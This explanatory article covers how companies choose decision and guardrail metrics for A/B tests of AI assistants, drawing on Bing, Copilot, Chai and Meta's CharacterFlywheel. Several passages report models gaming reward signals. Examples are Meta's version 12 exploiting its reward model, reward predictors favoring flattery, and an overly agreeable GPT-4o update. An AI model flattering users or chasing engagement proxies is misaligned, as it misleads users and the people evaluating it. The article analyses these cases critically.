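# Choosing decision metrics and guardrail metrics for A/B tests of AI assistants

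## How an A/B test decides whether a new model version ships

An A/B test randomly assigns users to the current version of a product or to a candidate version and compares their outcomes. Companies that run AI assistants such as ChatGPT or GitHub Copilot use these tests to decide whether a new version should replace the old one. The new version may use a different language model (the program that writes the answers), give the same model different instructions, or change how the app displays the output. Before an A/B test, engineers usually score candidates on fixed sets of prompts and try them out themselves, and only the few that do well reach live users.

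### Random assignment and the difference between arms

Each group of users in the test is called an arm. One arm keeps the current version (the control) and another gets the candidate (the treatment), and each user stays in the same arm across visits. The arms don't have to include all users. According to *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), Meta's engineers typically gave each arm 10 percent of traffic and measured the results over one week.

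Random assignment matters because people who choose a feature differ from people who don't. *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests* (Kohavi and Longbotham, 2023) gives an example from Microsoft Office 365, where users who see crashes and error messages are less likely to cancel, because heavy users see more crashes and also cancel less. An assistant's new model would similarly look better than it is if users picked it from a menu, since the most enthusiastic users would probably pick it first. Random assignment spreads enthusiastic and casual users evenly across the groups, and holidays and competitors' launches affect each group equally. As *A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) explains, the version is then the only consistent difference between the groups, so a difference in outcomes beyond chance must come from the version.

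Suppose a company puts 100,000 users in each arm and counts how many come back the following week. In the control arm 40,000 return, or 40.0 percent; in the treatment arm 40,600 return, or 40.6 percent. The estimated effect is the difference between the two averages, 0.6 percentage points. Another random draw of users would have given a slightly different number, so analysts report a confidence interval, the range of effect sizes that the data are compatible with at a stated level, usually 95 percent:

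difference ± 1.96 × √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here n is the number of users in an arm and s² is the variance of the metric in that arm. For a share p, the variance is p(1 − p). The interval in this example runs from about 0.2 to 1.0 points. It excludes zero, so the team can be fairly confident that the candidate brings more people back. With 10,000 users per arm and the same two percentages, the interval would run from about −0.8 to 2.0 points, so the team could not rule out that the candidate brings fewer people back.

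How many users a test needs also depends on the metric. *Practical Guide to Controlled Experiments on the Web* (Kohavi, Henne and Sommerfield, 2007) gives the example of an online shop where the average visitor spends $3.75 but most spend nothing. Detecting a 5 percent change in revenue takes more than 1.6 million users. Detecting a 5 percent change in the share of visitors who buy anything takes fewer than 500,000, because whether someone buys varies much less from person to person than how much they spend.

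### Four roles for a metric

Dmitriev and colleagues report that most teams at Microsoft compute hundreds of metrics for each test but use only a handful to decide whether to ship. They sort metrics into four roles.

The team looks first at data quality, to find out whether the test itself is sound. One effective check compares the sizes of the arms. If the plan was an equal split and the logs show 100,000 users in one arm and 98,000 in the other, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 100,000 tests. Perhaps the candidate crashes on older phones before the app records the visit. Those users then vanish from its arm, and the ones who remain look unusually content. This fault, called a sample ratio mismatch, is usually enough to invalidate the whole result. (The textbook *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (2020), by Kohavi, Tang and Xu, files the same check under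 "trust-related" guardrails, so the word guardrail has a wider sense in some of the literature.)

The overall evaluation criterion (OEC), or decision metric, is the metric or agreed combination of metrics used to decide which version wins. Kohavi and colleagues used the term for web experiments in 2007 and credited it to a 2001 book by Ranjit Roy, an engineering consultant who taught manufacturers to design experiments. Manufacturers often want several things from one product, measured in different units, and separate analyses may favor different designs. Roy combined the separate evaluations into a single criterion with a weight for each.

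Kohavi and colleagues wanted a single metric for web experiments for a similar reason. It makes an organization settle its trade-offs once, for many experiments. They also advised choosing the metric before the test starts. If two versions perform identically and a team compares them on 100 metrics, about five will appear to differ at the 95 percent confidence level, and someone will be tempted to call one of those metrics the goal.

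An OEC can still be too narrow. *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of the 2020 textbook, describes how a small change to ad headlines on Microsoft's search engine Bing raised revenue by 12 percent, worth over $100 million a year in the United States. Bing's OEC includes revenue but weighs it against signs of user experience, such as sessions per user, because a team that pursued revenue alone could cover the page in ads.

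A guardrail metric need not improve, but it must not get worse by more than a set amount, called the non-inferiority margin, which the team fixes before the test. For example, a team might accept a slowdown of up to 0.10 seconds in time to first token, the delay between sending a message and seeing the first piece of the answer. A candidate that is 0.04 seconds slower, with a confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.06, passes even though it is almost certainly slower. If the interval runs from −0.05 to 0.15, the candidate fails even though its slowdown is not statistically significant, because the true slowdown could plausibly exceed 0.10 seconds. Kohavi and colleagues warned against the common habit of launching after a "no significant difference" result, because the change may do harm that the test was too small to detect.

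The other metrics on the scorecard are diagnostic and help explain why the OEC did or didn't move. These local metrics are easy to misread. When MSN.com moved a block of links higher up its main page, clicks on the block rose by 74 percent, but the share of displays that led to a click fell by 40 percent because users saw the block three times as often.

### A recent test of a coding assistant

GitHub Copilot suggests edits while a programmer types. Its developers at Microsoft had been using three specialized models and wanted to merge them into one in two steps. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes how they chose among candidates. They ran saved copies of the model on 19 hand-picked cases, tested those that passed on four larger benchmarks, and then had people try the best ones. After these checks, they drew a small fraction of VS Code editor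 users and split them equally between versions. Most of these A/B tests ran for at least seven days, and none showed a sample ratio mismatch.

For the first step, the team chose two targets in advance, a shorter wait for suggestions and fewer output tokens. The guardrails measured how often users accepted, dismissed or ignored suggestions, how much accepted code they kept, and the share of users who accepted a suggestion on at least two days. The new model cut the time to display a suggestion by 6.77 percent and output tokens by 58.93 percent, with no statistically significant loss on any guardrail.

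In the second step, users dismissed 10.06 percent fewer suggestions, but this result was no longer significant after the analysts corrected for the number of comparisons. Output tokens rose by 20.98 percent, and the estimated effects on kept code were slightly negative but not significant. The team's rule was to accept a candidate only if it achieved its intended gain without a significant loss on a guardrail, and even then to consider the width of the intervals and hands-on testing. The team had reason to include hands-on testing, because during earlier work staff had noticed the model writing correct code a line or more away from where it belonged, a problem that neither the benchmarks nor the A/B tests had detected.

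### What is different about an assistant

A person who asks a chatbot for advice may read the answer and close the app without leaving any record of whether they acted on it. A shop, by contrast, can count purchases, and Copilot's developers can at least count accepted suggestions. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the goal is for users to do what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. OpenAI also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. A candidate model can help more users do what they came for and still have a lower return rate, or the reverse.

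The length of a conversation is especially hard to interpret. Someone may send ten messages because the answers are interesting, or because the first nine answers were wrong. Microsoft's *How to Evaluate LLMs* (2023) treats coming back to the bot for more information as a sign that the user accepted its response, and repeatedly rewording the same request as a sign of likely failure, but both add messages to the conversation. Kohavi and Longbotham describe the same problem with search engines, where a worse engine makes people type more queries, at least until they switch to a better one.

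The same model debugs code, explains lab results and talks with people who are grieving. An average quality score over all conversations gives the most weight to the most common uses, which may not be the ones where a bad answer does the most damage. Suppose 90 percent of conversations are about work and improve by one point, while the other 10 percent are personal and get worse by five. The average still rises by 0.4 points, so the candidate wins.

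The metric used to choose between versions often resembles the signal used to train them. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from Meta, where users of its chatbot can attach a heart emoji to an answer. The researchers trained a second model to predict which answers would get a heart. They used its predictions as a reward in training the chatbot, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, and to forecast how candidate versions would do with live users. They recommend using this forecast together with other checks to screen releases.

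The team then ran an A/B test that compared two versions trained with this reward against a baseline trained without it, and measured how often users gave each version a real heart. The version with a moderate weight on hearts got 9.7 percent more than the baseline, and the version with a heavy weight got 28 percent more. The test confirms that the training worked on real users, but it is much weaker evidence that the answers were better, because both versions had been trained to earn the hearts that the test counted. The heavily weighted version lost more helpfulness on the team's offline scores than the moderate one, and the team preferred the moderate one, whereas a company that decided on hearts alone would have shipped the heavily weighted version. OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too agreeable.

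### Microsoft's scorecard for language-model features

The framework in *How to Evaluate LLMs*, from the team that runs Microsoft's experimentation platform, is a useful example of how much a full scorecard includes.

| Part of the scorecard | What the team measures |
|---|---|
| Cost | Tokens in prompts and answers; "overloaded" errors from the server; tokens spent on answers nobody could use |
| Responsible use | Share of prompts that the content filter blocks; share of answers that it withholds |
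| Performance | Time to first token; requests per second; speed at which text appears |
| Usage | How many prompts lead to an answer, how many answers users see, and how many they accept or keep |
| Quality | Length of prompts and answers; how much users reword a prompt; thumbs up and thumbs down |
| Retention | Days of use; number of conversations; share of new users who come back |
| Productivity | Documents edited; text kept; time spent editing |

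A team can do some of this testing without risk to users. In what Microsoft calls a shadow experiment, both versions answer the same prompt, but the user sees only the current version's answer. The team can then compare cost, speed and filter rates, but it needs an ordinary A/B test to learn whether people like the new version's answers or come back to use it again.

Several of the measurements are less informative than their labels suggest. The filter rates count only what the filter catches, so they miss harmful answers that get past it. Few people press the thumbs buttons, and Microsoft notes that those who do are not representative. Answer length counts as an expense under cost and as a sign of substance under quality, so a model that writes longer answers looks worse in one row and possibly better in another.

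The framework uses a measure of the whole product's usefulness as the overall evaluation criterion (OEC) and leaves each product team to define it. Suppose a candidate model brings back more users, but the filter withholds more answers and token use rises by a fifth. The scorecard records all three changes accurately, but the team still has to decide whether to ship. Statistical rules can help combine these results, but the team must first choose which metric to base the decision on and which losses to rule out even if that metric improves.

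## What makes a metric fit to be the decision metric

A decision metric stands in for an outcome a company can't observe in a test of a week or two, usually whether people are better served and will keep using the product for years. It needs five properties. It should rise when users are better served and fall when they are worse served, and it should respond to real changes in a test of the size the company can run. It should also be available before the decision is due, cover all the users the decision affects, and be hard to raise without helping anyone. Plausible metrics often lack at least one of these properties, as Microsoft found with Bing.

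### The Bing bug that raised queries and revenue

Two of the executives' main goals for Bing were its share of all web searches and its revenue per search. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, a 2012 paper by Kohavi and colleagues, describes a Bing experiment in which a bug gave one arm very poor search results. Distinct queries per user in that arm rose by more than 10 percent, and revenue per user rose by more than 30 percent.

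People who hadn't found what they wanted typed another query. The ads also looked more relevant next to the bad results, so people clicked on them more. The paper compares this to a shop that raises its prices and earns more for a while, then loses customers to competitors. A team that used either number as its OEC would have shipped the bug.

To see what went wrong, the researchers split the monthly query count into three factors:

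distinct queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × distinct queries per session

A session begins with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. "Distinct" means that the same query typed twice in a row counts once.

The number of users can't help choose between versions, because the experiment's design fixes how many people are in each arm. If a search engine improves, sessions per user should rise because satisfied people return more often, and queries per session should fall because people find answers in fewer attempts. Fewer queries are a good sign only if users still complete their tasks, because people who give up also type fewer queries.

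Suppose each arm has 100,000 users. Control users average 10 sessions a month with 2 queries each, for a total of 2 million queries. In the arm with the bug, users average 9.8 sessions with 2.3 queries each, for a total of about 2.25 million. Total queries are almost 13 percent higher even though users are coming back less often.

Bing made sessions per user a key component of its overall evaluation criterion (OEC). Its researchers would have preferred tasks per user, but they had no good way to tell where one task ended and the next began. They still wanted revenue to grow, provided that measures such as sessions per user didn't get worse. Bing's lucrative change to ad headlines met that condition. The textbook *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* reports that it did no significant harm to the key measures of user experience.

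### The five properties in practice

In the Bing bug, the measured effect had the wrong sign. *Online Evaluation for Effective Web Service Development* (2018), a tutorial on testing web services, uses the term "directionality" for the requirement that a measured effect be positive when the change helps users and negative when it hurts them.

Sensitivity is the ability to detect a real effect. Microsoft Research's *STEDII Properties of a Good Metric* (2022) splits it into two probabilities, which multiply: the chance that a change moves the metric at all, and the chance that the test detects the movement. The second depends on how much the metric varies between users. With n users in each arm, a test has about an 80 percent chance of detecting a relative change of

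4 × (standard deviation ÷ mean) ÷ √n

If users average 10 sessions with a standard deviation of 15, a test with 100,000 users per arm can reliably detect a change of about 1.9 percent. Analysts can detect smaller changes by limiting the influence of extreme users. *Measuring Metrics* (Dmitriev and Wu, 2016) mentions that capping revenue at $10 per user let Bing detect changes 30 percent smaller with the same number of users. Such adjustments don't help if the candidate doesn't change how often people come back.

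Some metrics take too long to measure to be the decision metric. A team would have to run a test for several months before it could begin to compute the share of users who are active each month. Microsoft Research suggests using days active per user or sessions per user instead. For outcomes further away, analysts can use statistical surrogates, which are short-term measurements that predict a long-term result.

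A metric can leave out some successes or some users in ways that are hard to see. Dmitriev and Wu discuss a simple measure that counts a search as successful if the user clicks a result and stays on that page for more than 30 seconds. Someone who asks for the time in Rome and reads it at the top of the results page counts as a failure, so a feature that answered more questions directly would lower the metric. A new version of an assistant can also change which users are measured. If it annoys some people so much that they leave before the app asks for a rating, the average rating may go up.

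Finally, teams can raise some metrics without helping anyone, even when they aren't trying to game them. Dmitriev and Wu point out that it is fairly easy to move clicks from one part of a page to another but hard to increase the total. A team that judges its feature by clicks on that feature will therefore often record a success when it has only drawn clicks away from other teams' features. An assistant that ended every answer with a question would probably get more messages per conversation, whether or not the extra exchanges were useful.

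### Trying a metric on past experiments

A company that has run many A/B tests can check a proposed metric against them. Bing keeps a collection of past experiments that staff have labeled as good or bad for users. It includes typical experiments from different parts of the product, some run only to study behavior, and some with known bugs.

Dmitriev and Wu warn against labeling an experiment by whether its change shipped. Teams run some experiments only to learn from them, and others test early versions of a good idea that ships later in another form. Infrastructure changes often ship without affecting users. At Bing, the experiment's owner and a panel of analysts instead agree on each label, which is slow and expensive. They look at user studies and feedback as well as the existing metrics, since labels based only on existing metrics would favor those metrics over any new one.

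The analysts then compute the proposed metric for every labeled experiment and score it:

label agreement = max(N⁺, N⁻) ÷ N

N is the number of experiments. N⁺ is the number in which the metric moved significantly in the direction of the label, and N⁻ is the number in which it moved significantly the other way. The formula uses the larger of N⁺ and N⁻ because lower is better for some metrics, such as loading time.

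Queries per user, queries per session and the share of ads that people clicked all matched the labels better when they fell than when they rose, so the pattern from the Bing bug held over a much wider set of changes. Sessions per user, which the 2012 paper had recommended, scored lowest of the common metrics compared. A rise in sessions is still a good sign, since it usually means that people have switched some of their searching from a competitor, but few changes can cause that within a short test. Microsoft Research concludes that such metrics are poor measures of success but good guardrails in a mature product, because they are hard to raise and easy to damage.

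Small changes to a metric's definition can matter a lot. Bing had measured effort by the time from a user's first query to the first click. When the analysts counted only clicks after which the user stayed away from Bing for at least 30 seconds, the metric's agreement with the labels tripled and its sensitivity almost doubled. In two experiments, the old and new versions moved significantly in opposite directions, and the new version was correct in both.

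The score ignores wrong verdicts, which is a weakness. Suppose that in 100 past experiments one metric moves significantly 12 times and is always right, while another moves 60 times and is right 45 times. The second scores 0.45 against 0.12, though a quarter of its verdicts are wrong. Dmitriev and Wu accept this because the errors usually have known causes and other metrics reveal them. That is reasonable when analysts read the whole scorecard, but much less so when the decision rests on one metric. A fuller version of their formula subtracts a penalty for wrong verdicts.

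Many companies have no labels, but they can compare a proposed metric with their north star metric, the outcome they ultimately want to raise, such as how many people keep using the product. Chance can make the two metrics seem to agree. If one arm happens to contain more enthusiastic users, its clicks and its retention will both look better. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) reports that the noise in short-term metrics and long-term outcomes is correlated. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, checked for this at Netflix by splitting each experiment's users into two groups and relating the effect on clicks in one group to the effect on viewing in the other. The relationship was almost the same as without the split, so shared noise had not produced it.

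### Making the product worse on purpose

A team can also create an experiment with a known answer by making the product worse for a small group of users, then check whether the metric falls. *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics* (Zito, Greaves and colleagues, 2023) describes both this method and hand-labeled experiments as reasonable but hard to use on a large scale, citing Deng and Shi's *Data-Driven Metric Development for Online Controlled Experiments* (2016) for both.

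*Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance* (Song, Shi and Fu, 2013) describes a large experiment in which a commercial search engine deliberately gave the treatment group worse results. Earlier research had found that people who search successfully also search more often. This could be because frequent users are better at searching, an explanation that random assignment rules out.

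Users may partly make up for a worse product. *Fading Away* (Thomas, Scholer and Moffat, 2013) reports that people using a deliberately degraded search system avoided choosing the poor results as answers. A metric based only on the quality of the pages people opened would understate the damage.

For an AI assistant, a team could serve a weaker model to one arm, after confirming on fixed tasks and with human raters that the model is worse for the kinds of requests users make. Smaller models often answer faster, and some users might come back more often because of the shorter wait, which would make the result hard to interpret. The team would therefore add a delay to match the current model's speed. The team would also match the length and tone of the current model's answers as far as possible, keep the safety filters on, and send requests about medical emergencies or suicide to the current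 model.

The team would write down its predictions before starting. If the proposed metric falls, it has passed the test for this kind of damage. If it doesn't move and the confidence interval is narrow, it is too insensitive to protect users from a change of this size. If it rises, as queries did at Bing, the team should not use it to choose versions. Messages per conversation might well rise, because people would have to ask again.

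Testing two levels of degradation would tell the team more than testing one, since a metric that detects a terrible model may miss a slightly worse one. A metric that falls when the model is degraded may still fail to detect improvements, as can happen with sessions per user. Short-term approval can favor a flattering model, so the team could also add an arm in which the answers are equally accurate but more complimentary. A good decision metric shouldn't rise in that arm.

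An A/B test leaves the users who get the weaker model worse off. If 40 percent of users normally return, a test needs about 38,000 people in each arm to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop of one percentage point in that share.

### Why direction and sensitivity pull apart

Zito and colleagues compared 70 metrics across more than 300 experiments on a large recommendation system. The more often a metric moved significantly, the less closely it tended to track the long-term north star. In their main analysis, the north star was the number of daily active users in the last week of a 30-day test. Of the 70 metrics, the number of daily active users early in the test was the least sensitive and the most closely correlated with the north star.

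This is probably because some metrics measure behavior further removed from the change than others. A person who sees a new recommendation either clicks it or doesn't. Whether they are still using the product a month later also depends on work, holidays, friends and competitors, so the effect of the recommendation is small and the variation around it is large.

Netflix has the same difficulty with measurements that are much more closely related. Chou found a significant effect on clicks in about 60 percent of 50 treatment arms from 15 tests, but a significant effect on plays, which matter more to the company, in only about 25 percent.

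A combination of metrics can do better than any one of them. Zito and colleagues searched for weighted averages whose sensitivity could not be increased without reducing their correlation with the north star. They chose one and tried it on more than 500 experiments over the next six months. It moved significantly 8.5 times as often as the short-term north star. In the experiments where the long-term north star moved significantly, the combination also moved significantly 72 percent of the time, always in the same direction, while the short-term north star did so about 40 percent of the time. In other analyses, they had seen movements in opposite directions, but in fewer than 1 percent of experiments. This is good evidence that a combined metric can predict activity a few weeks later. It doesn't show that the changes were good for users, because the north star was a measure of activity.

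They also advise teams to try improving the experiment before building a proxy metric. The north star metric may be sensitive enough to use directly if the test is larger, runs longer, or counts only the users whom the change could have affected.

### Goodhart's law in launch decisions

Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. A company that ships whatever raises its proxy metric will therefore increasingly ship changes that raise the proxy without improving the outcome it was meant to represent.

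Part of the problem is selection, which occurs even if nobody tries to exploit the metric. Chou simulated experiments in which the true effects on a proxy and a north star had a correlation of 0.8. Among candidates with no true effect on the north star, a team that decides on the north star ships 5 percent by mistake, the rate set by its statistical threshold. Chou's settings imply that a team that decides on the proxy alone ships about 28 percent of these candidates with 1,000 users per arm and about 45 percent with 20,000.

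More data makes the error more common here, because many of these candidates really do raise the proxy and a larger test detects that more reliably. With unlimited data the error rate would reach 50 percent, since half of them raise the proxy and half lower it. Chou therefore recommends a weighted average that gives more weight to the proxy in small tests and to the north star in large ones. For the Netflix data, the best weight on clicks is 100 percent below about 2 million users per arm, 52 percent at 5 million, and only about 10 percent at 25 million.

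People also adapt to the metric. A team validates it on past experiments, most of which colleagues designed for other reasons. Once the company uses the metric to decide what ships, those colleagues learn which changes raise it and propose more of them, so the correlation found in the past experiments may no longer hold. Engineers can even train an assistant on a signal close to the metric, as Meta did with heart emojis.

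Zito and colleagues recalculate their weights every five or six months for this reason. They also recommend a long-term holdback, a group of users who receive none of the changes that the proxy approved. Suppose the proxy predicted 0.5 percent more active users from each of 20 launches, or about 10 percent in total, but everyone else is only 3 percent more active than the holdback group. Some of the shortfall will be luck, since launches chosen for their good results tend to have overestimated effects, but a gap that large is a good reason to stop trusting the proxy until the team has retested it.

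## Activity and return visits as the decision metric

Most companies already count how many people use their product and how often, so these counts are an obvious choice for the decision metric. They can measure engagement (how much people use the assistant) or retention (the share of users who come back within a stated period). The exact formula matters because two activity metrics can move in opposite directions in the same test.

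### How to calculate them

Daily active users (DAU) is the number of people who use the assistant on a given day, and weekly active users (WAU) is the number who use it at least once in seven days. Someone who uses the assistant on five days of the week adds one to DAU on each of those days but only one to WAU. In an A/B test, analysts divide both counts by the number of users in the arm. The table gives an example for an arm of 1,000 users.

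| Metric | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Daily active share | Average DAU ÷ users in the arm | 300 ÷ 1,000 = 30% |
| Weekly active share | WAU ÷ users in the arm | 600 ÷ 1,000 = 60% |
| N-day retention | Users who come back within N days of their first visit ÷ users who made a first visit | 450 ÷ 600 = 75% |
| Sessions per user | Sessions ÷ users in the arm | 3,000 ÷ 1,000 = 3 |
| Messages per user | Messages ÷ users in the arm | 8,400 ÷ 1,000 = 8.4 |

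Definitions vary between companies. Some count a user as retained only if they come back on day N itself, which gives a much lower number. Some divide messages by active users only, which in this example gives 14 messages per user instead of 8.4.

A one-week test is too short to measure seven-day retention properly, because someone who first sees the new version on the sixth day has only one day left to return. Hu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillChain*, tested revised instructions for handling different kinds of requests in an Alibaba shopping assistant that answers questions about photos. The revised instructions raised the return rate within the test week by 1.15 percentage points. To measure full seven-day retention, the team followed the same users for another seven days and found a gain of 1.61 points.

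Gains are often much smaller than that. *SERM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that judges the relevance of search results on a ByteDance platform. Negative feedback from users fell by 1.2 percent, while 14-day retention rose by only 0.036 percent. The platform treats a change of 0.01 percent as meaningful because it has so many users. If 40 percent of users normally returned, a test would need about 190 million people in each arm for an 80 percent chance of detecting a relative gain of 0.036 percent. Most companies have too few users to detect a gain this small.

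### Why companies favor them

Activity metrics cover every user, whereas few people rate answers. Server logs record every visit, including the last visit of someone who gives up on the product. Collecting this data doesn't require interrupting users with a question, and the same count can be used for conversations as different as debugging and relationship advice.

These metrics also track revenue. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* reports record numbers of daily and weekly active users and describes adoption as the source of revenue. Revenue would be a poor decision metric for a one-week test, because most people pay nothing and subscribers usually pay once a month. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) uses card transactions to estimate that about 2.9 percent of US consumers were paying for a major AI service in April 2026. It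 also finds that providers keep only 20 to 45 percent of paying customers from one year to the next, and that switching rises around major model releases. A version that keeps more people using the assistant could therefore be worth a lot of money.

### What advertising changes

Subscriptions give a company little reason to want longer conversations. A subscriber on a flat monthly plan pays the same for 5 messages as for 50, and the extra 45 cost money to answer. Advertising gives the company more reason to want them, since each additional message may be another chance to show an ad.

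ChatGPT began carrying ads in February 2026, and by October The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reported more than 100,000 advertisers in 83 countries. At the end of August, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put ad revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion. At that rate, ads bring in about $250 million a quarter, around 2.5 percent of the $10 billion in revenue that The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reported for the third quarter. Subscriptions and business customers still matter far more to the company, but the ads help pay for a free service with more than a billion weekly users.

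Only Free and Go users see ads. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, reports that about three-quarters of Free requests and 57.6 percent of Go requests in September were unrelated to work. Many personal conversations produce no finished document or working program to show whether the extra messages helped.

OpenAI has promised that ads will not influence ChatGPT's answers. It also screens conversations to keep ads out of emotionally vulnerable contexts, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026). These rules govern the ads, so a company could follow them and still choose its models by how many messages people send. A model that got more messages by ending every answer with a question would probably earn more from ads, even if no advertiser influenced its answers. Outsiders can't tell whether ad revenue has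 influenced OpenAI's choice of models, but the incentive to choose them by message count is stronger than it was before February.

### Engagement experiments at Chai

Companies that offer chatbots for entertainment and companionship treated engagement as the goal early on. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes experiments at Chai Research, which runs a social chatbot platform. The team trained a reward model, a second model that scores possible answers, on records of how people behaved in conversations. The chatbot wrote several answers to each message, and the system discarded those with low scores. In A/B tests on groups of 10,000 new daily users, this method made the average conversation up to 70 percent longer and raised retention by more than 30 percent.

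A later paper from Chai, *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), warned that retention may not match what a company truly cares about. It proposed average time spent per visiting user instead, on the grounds that good conversations hold people's attention for longer. The researchers tracked the share of each group that was active at time t and described how it declined with a curve:

engagement = α × t^γ

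Here α sets the starting level and γ the rate of decline. The curve helps separate a chatbot that is exciting on the first day from one that people keep using. If two chatbots start at the same level and their values of γ differ by 0.1, the one that declines more slowly has about 40 percent more engagement on day 30. But neither time spent nor retention can show whether people were glad of the time they spent.

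### Meta's CharacterFlywheel

*CharacterFlywheel* is the most detailed public account of a company choosing chatbot models by engagement. Meta lets people create and talk to AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Starting from Meta's Llama 3.1, the team built 15 versions of the chatbot behind these characters, eight of them after the public launch in July 2024. For each version, annotators compared pairs of answers and chose the more engaging one. The team trained reward models on these choices, trained the chatbot to score well on the reward models, and then ran a one-week A/B test on live users.

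The two decision metrics were engagement breadth and engagement depth:

breadth = average over all users of (periods in which the user was active ÷ periods in the test)

depth = total engagement in the arm ÷ users with any engagement

The appendix mentions average daily participation and total sends as examples. Breadth is therefore roughly the daily active share, and depth is roughly the number of messages per active user. The team reported each result as a percentage change from the control arm:

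lift = 100 × (treatment average ÷ control average − 1)

The table shows the lifts for the eight versions tested after launch. It also shows how often a reward model rated the new version's answers above the old one's, first on prompts from ordinary users and then on prompts from Meta's internal testing.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user prompts | Win rate, internal prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
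| 8 | −0.38% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.73% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.09% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.47% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.12% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.41% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Meta reports that seven of the eight versions improved both breadth and depth of engagement. The largest gains were 8.8 percent in breadth and 19.4 percent in depth, from different versions. However, the table shows gains on both metrics for only six versions, and only four of those (versions 10, 11, 13 and 14) had statistically significant gains on both.

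Images contributed to the gains, along with better conversation. Version 9 introduced images on request, which raised breadth by 1.7 percent over a text-only version. In version 10, the chatbot began to add images without being asked, and the team considers this the main reason for that version's gain.

### The failure of version 12

Version 12 looked like the best model so far by the reward model's scores on user prompts, with a win rate of 70.7 percent. With real users, breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9 percent (confidence interval −5.6 to −0.2). The team concluded that training had pushed the chatbot toward answers that the reward model scored highly but people didn't enjoy. Its win rate of only 43.7 percent on internal prompts had been a warning.

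The paper also blames a surge in emojis, which made the answers seem formulaic. Its figures are inconsistent on this point, since the appendix lists emojis in 16.7 percent of version 12's answers, a smaller share than in version 10's. In a separate experiment, researchers hid emojis from the reward model so that it couldn't reward them. The average number per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training, because the chatbot was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

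After version 12, the team set a ceiling of 65 percent on the reward model's win rate and aimed for 60. The paper reports that later versions stayed within it, but version 14 had a win rate of 68.1 percent on user prompts and the largest gain in breadth of any version. Version 11 had also exceeded 65 percent and done well. A large gap between the two win rates may be a better warning sign. The gap was 27 points for version 12 and 11 points or less for every other version, but one failure is too little evidence for a firm rule.

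The team also trained models to predict user actions, such as giving a thumbs up or sending another message within ten minutes. It decided against using these predictions as a direct reward because they favored flattery. People often gave a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when flattering goodbyes are common. The team still used the predictions to help select training examples.

Meta tracked many other features of the answers, including length, tone, needless refusals and whether a character followed its creator's instructions. It also ran safety checks before each release. The paper describes the product as centered on entertainment, social connections and well-being. But it doesn't measure whether users felt less lonely, slept worse, saw their friends less or wished they had spent less time chatting, so a 19.4 percent rise in depth could be good or bad for them.

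### How new users can lower the average

Depth has a flaw that comes from its denominator. Suppose each arm has 1,000 users. In the control arm, 500 of them are active and send 10 messages each. The candidate keeps all 500 just as active and also attracts 100 light users, who send 2 messages each:

control depth = 5,000 ÷ 500 = 10

treatment depth = (5,000 + 200) ÷ 600 ≈ 8.7

Depth falls by 13 percent even though nobody uses the product less. A version that drives away light users will raise the average among those who stay, even if none of them uses the product more. Random assignment doesn't prevent this, because the version affects who counts as active.

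The simplest remedy is to divide by everyone in the arm, including those who sent nothing. Messages per user then rise from 5.0 to 5.2, which is correct. Analysts can still show where the change came from:

messages per user = share of users active at least once × messages per active user

In the example, the share rises from 50 to 60 percent while messages per active user fall from 10 to 8.7. Meta reports breadth next to depth, which gives some protection against misreading such changes. Versions 11 and 13 raised both by clear margins, so a loss of light users is unlikely to explain their gains in depth.

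### Whether return visits prove usefulness

In August 2025, OpenAI said that time spent is a poor measure of success and that return visits are a better one. It reasoned that people come back because ChatGPT is useful, and that those it helps will want to subscribe long term. The same day, it introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. A successful reminder shortens the session, so it would look like a failure in a test that measured minutes, but might not in one that measured return visits.

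Useful answers plausibly bring people back. The decision metric relies on the reverse inference, that people who come back got useful answers. This inference is less certain because people also return for other reasons.

People sometimes return because the first answer failed. Suppose 1,000 people each bring one task, and the current version completes 80 percent of the tasks while a worse candidate completes 60 percent. If half of the people whose task failed try again the next day, and a fifth of the satisfied people return with something new, next-day retention is 26 percent for the current version and 32 percent for the candidate, so the worse version wins on this metric. The order may reverse after a month, as frustrated people give up. If 60 percent of the satisfied people and 40 percent of the others are still using the product then, the current version leads by 56 percent to 52. A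 team could reduce this error by checking whether a returning user's first request repeats an earlier one.

People who open the app every morning out of habit will probably keep doing so for a week even if the answers get worse, so a short test can miss the harm. A candidate can also raise retention by creating new habits without becoming more useful, for example by breaking off a story each night and promising to continue tomorrow.

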